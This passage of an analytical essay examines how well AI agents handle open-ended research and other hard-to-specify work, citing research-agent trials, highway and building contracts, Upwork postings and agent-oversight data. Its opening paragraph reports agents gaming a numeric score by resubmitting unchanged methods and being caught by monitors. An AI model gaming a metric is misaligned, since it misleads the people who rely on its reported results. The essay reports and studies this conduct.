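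A numerical target can also lead agents to cheat. Monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, as Sol and Fable 5 did in Epoch's test. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind in their two main runs, which had no score to inflate. Those agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. An exact measure makes work easier to delegate, but someone then has to monitor how the worker meets it.

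Mathematics has the most complete specifications. AI systems have proved some long-standing conjectures, which mathematicians had written down before the work began. Programs can check a formal proof.

A conjecture can be very hard to prove and still be easier to delegate than the retailer's report, because the worker knows exactly what to produce and checking the result takes little effort. People still have to make sure that the version given to the checking program means the same as the original conjecture, but they can do that without following the proof. The search for a proof can involve a great deal of discovery, since nobody knows beforehand which route will work. When a checker rejects false steps, an agent can abandon a failed route with some confidence. The TabPFN agent had no comparable way to tell whether six failures meant that the detector was impossible or that it should try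 harder.

The success in mathematics may be partly due to stronger models as well as to the clear target. The study by Chen and colleagues is the closer comparison with the shadow evaluations because it used the same model as Kirgis and colleagues, but it did not require a paper that experts would accept.

### Whether the failures come from scoping

Some of the failures probably come from the set-up. The shadow evaluations required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had failed, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its negative result. The agents also had no contact with the authors and could consult only AI reviewers. Dunbar's biologists had colleagues to correct their conclusions at laboratory meetings, and a graduate student with a six-day project would normally talk to a supervisor at least once. The most lenient AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts,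 and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), another assessment of research agents, concludes that this tool cannot be trusted on its own and that computing power is not the bottleneck. The second conclusion fits the unspent budgets.

Neither a different harness nor the changes that Kirgis and colleagues made after their pilots fixed the problem. Agents in the pilots had settled on an approach too early, so the team set a 48-hour minimum for exploration, which a subagent could waive if it judged that the agent had explored enough. The agents still stopped exploring early. A simple further test would let the agent question the authors for half an hour each day. If the papers then improved a great deal, the agent had been missing context that the authors had.

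Other failures, such as mismanaging a budget or forgetting a page limit, would matter in any long task and look like general weaknesses that newer models may not have. Kirgis and colleagues compared the agents' failure to rethink with a finding that models such as Opus 4.8 did not get better at a complex board game even after 30 attempts. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that later models, Claude Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4, improved substantially over ten games. However, a player can tell from the result whether a change of plan has worked, so the game is closer to the fixed-target studies than to an open question.

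Stronger models have not yet closed the gap at Epoch either. The six that Hong found short of the standard for employees included the two ranked highest on Epoch's index of general capability. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay on the shadow evaluations, proposes repeating them regularly to measure how quickly agents overcome their limits, for example through more targeted training. Such training needs a reliable judge of research. The AI reviewers rejected the agents' drafts consistently enough to look promising in that role, but both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the reviewers would recognise a good one.

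Scoping remains the best explanation for the pattern across the trials. Opus 4.8 kept improving its results for two days straight when people chose the measure, but when it had to decide what would count as convincing evidence, it chose small tests and trusted the results. Rating agents task by task would miss this weakness. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. The agents in the shadow evaluations would have scored well on reviewing literature, writing code and running experiments, but they failed at deciding, after an experiment, which of those tasks to do next.

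To confirm this, researchers could give an agent the same question along with the hypotheses, data sets and comparisons that the human authors chose. If the agent then produced an acceptable paper, scoping was the obstacle. Epoch's experiment with the SDPO paper came close to this design and suggests a mixed answer, since Fable 5 fell short even when it was given the method.

The trials bear on claim 3, that the specification cannot be separated from the person who does the work. The agent investigated, chose the design and carried it out without handing anything off, so dividing the work cannot explain the failures. Keeping discovery and execution together may sometimes be necessary, but it was not enough here.

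Failures like these also affect what a client can safely accept. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety research includes many tasks that are hard to supervise, and that automating it could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Astra's pilot study is a small example. Epoch's staff caught the mistake because they knew the subject and looked closely. A client who delegates discovery because they lack time or knowledge would find it hard to catch the same mistake.

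Some agents have reportedly done well with less guidance. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from "a fairly underspecified prompt". OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. The prompt may have been short because the company's existing tools, earlier models and tests supplied most of the specification, as a standard design did for Simon's architect. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page document on the models' safety and abilities does not mention Sol's contribution, so it is hard to tell how much Sol decided.

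The Decoder also reports Anthropic's statement that Claude can handle incremental work between major shifts in approach, with people making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Those few decisions could still include most of what matters. The retail analyst made dozens of choices about which figures to extract and how to split them, and almost any competent person or agent could have made most of them. But one of those choices was to call finance, and without that call the rest would have led to the wrong report.

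## Records of contracts, freelance hiring and AI use

Contracts, job postings and usage logs record how buyers dealt with work they could not fully describe. Unlike the open-question trials, which researchers set up to find out where agents fail, these records come from buyers who mainly wanted a job finished, such as a company putting up an office or a state repaving a road. The buyers had real money at stake, but nobody varied one thing at a time, so it is often hard to tell why they acted as they did.

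### Buildings and roads

A company that wants a new building can send drawings to several contractors and take the best bid, or choose one contractor and negotiate. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2009), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, examined private building contracts awarded in Northern California from 1995 to 2000, almost half of which were negotiated. Their analysis suggests that competitive bidding may perform poorly when a project is complex, its design is incomplete and few bidders are available. Bidding may also discourage useful conversation, since a contractor who spots a mistake in the drawings has little reason to tell a buyer who may hire someone else.

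Private buyers therefore bought hard-to-specify work differently, as Bajari and Tadelis's earlier model had predicted, but they still delegated it. Negotiation brings in the builder before the drawings are complete, so the same firm helps work out what to build and then builds it. Buyers would do this if claim 3 were true and the specification could not be separated from the people doing the work. But complex buildings also tend to have fewer qualified contractors, and a buyer with two candidates gains little from an auction even when the drawings are perfect.

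California's highway department, Caltrans, buys paving work through competitive bidding. State engineers list the items of work, such as laying asphalt, and estimate the quantity of each. Contractors bid a price per unit, and the lowest estimated total normally wins. The estimates are almost never exactly right, and a contractor who expects a particular error can profit from it. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2007) gives the example of a contractor who expects a job to need more asphalt and less sidewalk than the engineers estimated.

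| Item | Engineers' estimate | Quantity the contractor expects | Ordinary price | Skewed price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt (tons) | 25,000 | 30,000 | $25.00 | $26.60 |
| Sidewalk (square yards) | 10,000 | 7,000 | $9.00 | $5.00 |
| Rumble strips | 50 | 50 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Total bid | | | $715,250 | $715,250 |
| Payment if the contractor is right | | | $813,250 | $833,250 |

The two bids look equally cheap, but the skewed one pays the contractor $20,000 more. Caltrans can reject heavily skewed bids, and it may renegotiate a price when the quantity is off by 25% or more, as it is for the sidewalk here. The person a client hires may therefore know better than the client where the gaps in an incomplete brief are.

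Skewed prices were a small part of the problem. Bajari and colleagues were mainly interested in adaptation costs, which are the costs of a change beyond the extra work itself, such as idle crews and disputes over who caused the problem. One of the researchers had seen such costs as a college student, on a crew laying asphalt over a concrete highway about 30 years old. Earlier crews had filled its cracks with latex, which burst through the new surface when the hot asphalt touched it. Labourers had to dig the latex out of thousands of cracks by hand while trucks waited to unload, often for an hour. The contractor wanted to use machines, the state insisted on hand tools, and they renegotiated the price at length. Apparently nobody had foreseen the problem before paving began, as in claim 2.

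The study estimated these costs from how bids responded to the changes that contractors could expect. If extra payments were pure profit, competition would push bids down by a dollar for every dollar expected. For some kinds of change, bids instead rose by about two dollars for every dollar expected, so the changes must have cost contractors more than they brought in. The 2007 draft covers 414 paving contracts and 1,938 bids from 1999 and 2000, and puts adaptation costs at about 10% of the winning bid. The published article, *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014), gives a range of 7.5% to 14%, or $75,000 to $140,000 on a $1 million contract. The publicly traded contractors reported profit margins below 3%, so they could not have absorbed costs of that size, and Caltrans paid them through higher bids.

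The estimate depends on a model in which all bidders foresee changes equally well, though several alternative calculations also produced large figures. Paving is fairly easy to specify, with an average of 33 items per project in the 2007 data, yet gaps in the plans still cost about a tenth of the price. Perfect plans would therefore save Caltrans only about a tenth of the price, so it should leave gaps wherever closing them would cost more than that. Caltrans hired outside firms for all this work despite the gaps.

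Bajari and colleagues also cite Boston's Big Dig, a highway project on which 12,000 changes to more than 150 contracts led to $1.6 billion in cost overruns. The *Boston Globe* traced $737 million of this to incomplete designs and $357 million to site conditions that differed from the designs, though responsibility for the overruns is still in dispute. The incomplete designs fit claim 1, that full specification is costly, because engineers could presumably have finished them with more time and money. However, an engineer does not always know that a design is incomplete. The unexpected site conditions are closer to claim 2, although more test drilling might have revealed some of them.

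### Custom software

Clients usually buy custom software either at a fixed price or on time-and-materials terms, paying for the hours worked. Olken's *Firms/Contracts Lecture 1* explains that the choice matters because nobody knows how difficult a software project is until they start working on it. The supplier pays for unexpected work under a fixed price, while the client pays for it on time-and-materials terms, much as under a cost-plus contract.

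Banerjee and Duflo (2000), in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, collected details of 230 projects by 125 Indian software firms. Contracts varied with firm characteristics that suggest a good reputation, so they did not depend only on how hard the work was to specify. Established firms were more likely to work on time-and-materials terms. Reputation also affected who paid after the two sides renegotiated. Olken notes that a new supplier may have to take a loss at first to establish a relationship.

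Rathinam's later study of the same industry, *Determinants of Inter-Firm Contractual Relations* (2004), treated the choice of contract as depending on the project's complexity and uncertainty as well as on the supplier's age, repeat business and quality certificates. In *An Empirical Study of Online Software Outsourcing* (2010), Lin, Viswanathan and Agarwal looked at an online marketplace where suppliers bid for jobs. They found that a supplier's online reputation helped it win work more under one kind of contract than the other.

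Time-and-materials terms can therefore mean that the job is vague, that the client trusts the supplier, or both. A client who trusts a supplier can start with a thin brief and pay as the work develops, so reputation partly replaces specification. This is one way around claim 1 that doesn't require better briefs. An AI agent might earn similar trust through a good record with one client, but it has no profits to lose when a job overruns, so a fixed price would have to bind the company selling it.

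### What clients ask for on Upwork

Two publications on the freelance marketplace Upwork, both from November 2026, present the same study and so count as one piece of evidence. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* announces the research, and *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, written by three researchers from OpenAI and three from Upwork, reports the results in full. Both companies have an interest in the findings, since OpenAI sells the AI and Upwork depends on clients continuing to hire people.

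To measure how clients combine tasks, the researchers grouped more than 3,000 descriptions of activities into about 400 standard tasks and counted how many distinct tasks each job posting contained. A language model classified a posting as AI-related if the job called for AI skills or tools, or involved improving something AI had produced. An AI-related project might combine AI-generated video with editing and motion graphics. The researchers called any pair of tasks in a posting uncommon if fewer than 200 postings had combined those tasks before generative AI.

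| | AI-related postings | Other postings |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of distinct tasks | 3.35 | 3.19 |
| Average share of task pairs that were uncommon | 8.4% | 2.4% |
| Fixed-price budget | 52% higher | |
| Posted hourly rate | 1.5% higher | |
| Hours worked in the first 90 days | 41% higher | |

The differences in budgets, rates and hours are adjusted for the type of work and the month. AI-related projects were mostly bigger, and only slightly better paid by the hour. Working 41% more hours at a 1.5% higher rate raises earnings by about 43%, which is most of the 52% gap in fixed-price budgets.

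The bundle models predict that clients will buy several tasks from one person when separating them is expensive, and the postings are consistent with that. But the difference in size is small, about one extra task in every six postings. The uncommon pairs are more striking because, in almost all of them, both tasks had appeared in many earlier postings but seldom together. These pairs most often combined an AI task with a traditional one.

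The researchers make no causal claim. They compare AI-related postings with other postings, not the same clients before and after they adopted AI. Adding a chatbot to an application may also be a larger project than maintaining one. They suggest that clients may be exploring more alternatives or spending longer on refinement, which would include some discovery, but the extra hours could also be ordinary programming. A posting lists the tasks the client knew to ask for on the first day. The retailer's posting would have listed a price comparison and a customer survey, and the call to the finance department would have appeared only in the analyst's hours.

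AI-related work also became more varied. The researchers measured this by the effective number of tasks, which is

1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares of each task)

The effective number of tasks would be 2 if two tasks each made up half of the work, and about 1.2 if one made up 90% and the other 10%. For AI-related postings, it rose from 14.6 in early 2023 to 21.2 in late 2025. Building chatbots and machine-learning models remained the largest activity, but its share fell from 21.8% to 17.8%. Most of the tasks that gained share involved producing a finished product, such as a video, or handling a business function, such as running a social-media campaign. Clients may therefore be handing over larger pieces of work that include more of the decisions.

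### Which kinds of freelance work shrank

If being hard to specify protected work from AI, the work that is easiest to describe should have shrunk most. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises earlier studies of freelance markets that partly support this. Demand for writing and translation fell, most steeply for short-term jobs, which probably have the simplest briefs. Another of those studies found 21% fewer postings for writing and coding jobs that AI could automate, relative to more manual work, and a 17% drop for image creation. But short jobs are also cheap, so clients risk little by trying AI on them. Clients can also often tell at a glance whether a picture will do, even if they could not have described it.

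The Upwork study matches categories of work on the marketplace with activities in ChatGPT conversations. Of the 63 categories, 43 followed the pattern that simple substitution would produce, in which a category's share of postings fell if people used ChatGPT heavily for that activity and rose if they used it lightly. Content writing is the clearest example, with 14.5% of ChatGPT conversations but only about 1.3% of postings.

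The other 20 categories did not fit, and how easily their tasks can be specified does not explain the changes either. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, mobile development's share of all postings rose 2.27 percentage points while web development's fell 1.98, although an app is not obviously harder to describe than a website. Data analysis and testing, the category closest to the retail analyst's job, fell from 1.07% of postings to 0.78%. The market research and product reviews category also lost a little share. The need for discovery may protect a job, but it did not protect these two categories in the freelance market, though both also contain plenty of routine work.

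Some of the missing jobs may be work that clients now do themselves with AI. A manager who explores the sales figures with ChatGPT does not have to brief anyone, because the person who knows the business is also doing the analysis. That would save the effort of specifying the task, described in claim 1, and keep discovery and execution together, as claim 3 requires. Upwork's data cannot show how many clients did this.

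Upwork (2026) reported in July that AI was raising the premium on work that depends on judgement and putting pressure on execution tasks. The report combined marketplace data with a survey of 2,400 skilled US workers. The November study found hardly any premium in hourly rates for AI-related work, but it did not compare judgement with execution, so the two results are compatible.

### How often people steer AI agents

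According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. This might seem to be strong evidence that people cannot fully specify such work in advance, since coding is the work that agents do best and DeepMind's engineers have good reason to use them well.

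But a person may steer an agent because a correction takes only a sentence. It may be sensible to start with a rough request and fix what comes back, even when a full specification would have been possible. Caltrans has good reason to plan because stopping a paving crew is expensive. "Steer or contribute" could also cover anything from changing the goal to fixing a small mistake. And an engineer may well have chosen and scoped the other 12% of the changes before the agent started.

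Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined when people intervened in the work of Claude Code, its coding agent, several model generations ago. New users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic explains this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary.

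About a third of the interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, which fits claim 1, because the user often knew the missing detail and had not written it down. Only about one in twenty changed the requirements partway through, which would fit claim 2. That share understates how often people discover what they want along the way, because it leaves out people who wait for the agent to finish and then ask for something different. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

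One developer's essay, published by the technology publisher O'Reilly, argues that a short prompt only appears to save effort, because the person later has to review and correct the work repeatedly. It recommends detailed specifications for predictable work that is easy to test, such as data transformations. For exploratory work, it recommends stating what must be true, what must not happen, what evidence the AI agent has to supply and which decisions remain with people. The two approaches resemble a fixed-price contract for a warehouse and a looser one for a hospital. The essay also warns that when an agent faithfully carries out a flawed specification, the result may pass every check and the mistake becomes harder to trace. These are one practitioner's opinions, without measurements.

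### Paying for each resolved case

Some AI companies charge by result, which requires the buyer and seller to agree on what a result is. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, introduced a price of 99 cents for each enquiry its AI agent, Fin, resolves. An enquiry counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves without asking for more help. Staff deal with the rest, and Intercom charges no resolution fee for those.

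This arrangement avoids the difficulty of separating the routine parts of calls from the delicate ones, which the manager at the Hangzhou customer-service firm described. The client does not have to sort enquiries beforehand, because Fin sorts them by trying to answer them. The client also does not specify the right answer to any question, only a sign that the customer got one.

The sign is imperfect. Suppose Fin closes 600 of 1,000 enquiries, but 60 of those customers gave up in frustration. The client pays $59.40 for these failures and may not find out about them until the customers leave. This error is tolerable when there are thousands of similar cases and each matters little, since the client can check a sample. It would be much more serious for the retailer. The managing director, who suspected competitors, might well have accepted the price survey and asked no further questions, and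 the case would have counted as resolved under Intercom's definition.

Outcome pricing is therefore good evidence that buyers and sellers can agree on how to test whether a customer enquiry has been resolved. It also depends on the seller's willingness to bear the risk of failure. If nobody sells strategy advice by outcome, the reason could be that nobody can define the outcome, or that it depends on too many things the adviser does not control.

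### Trust, liability and habit

Clients may keep people involved in well-specified work too. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reports 2025 Upwork data in which managers trusted work by people, with or without AI, more than work by AI alone, and the gap was widening. A client who feels this way will hire a person to translate a contract even though the brief is complete. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gives other reasons people might remain essential, including customers who want human contact and institutions that need a person to be accountable. Habit may also matter, since firms have had little time to reorganise jobs around AI agents.

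These explanations predict different things. If distrust is the main reason people steer agents, they should loosen their control as they gain experience, as Claude Code's users did when they stopped approving every action. If it is liability, control should stay tight wherever a mistake would be serious, even on a tax return with a perfect brief. If it is habit, new companies should steer their agents less than old ones doing the same work. If it is the difficulty of specifying tasks, people should steer most on open-ended ones, and should keep steering even when they trust the agent and a mistake would do little harm.

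DeepMind's 88% combines all of the company's code changes, so it cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Upwork's postings cannot either, because clients who want AI work may differ from other clients in their trust in freelancers, their budgets and how clearly they know what they want.

Bajari and colleagues faced a similar problem with highways. A road that needed many changes might also have been expensive for other reasons, so a high bid did not prove that the changes had raised it. As one check, they used the identity of the Caltrans engineer in charge of each project, because engineers have some discretion over extra payments and use it differently. A company could do something similar with AI agents if some of its managers supervise more closely than others and it assigns tasks to managers by rota. If close supervision made open-ended work much better but didn't improve work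 with clear briefs, managers would more likely be steering the open-ended tasks because they are hard to specify. If supervision made no difference to either, the managers may well be stepping in out of habit.
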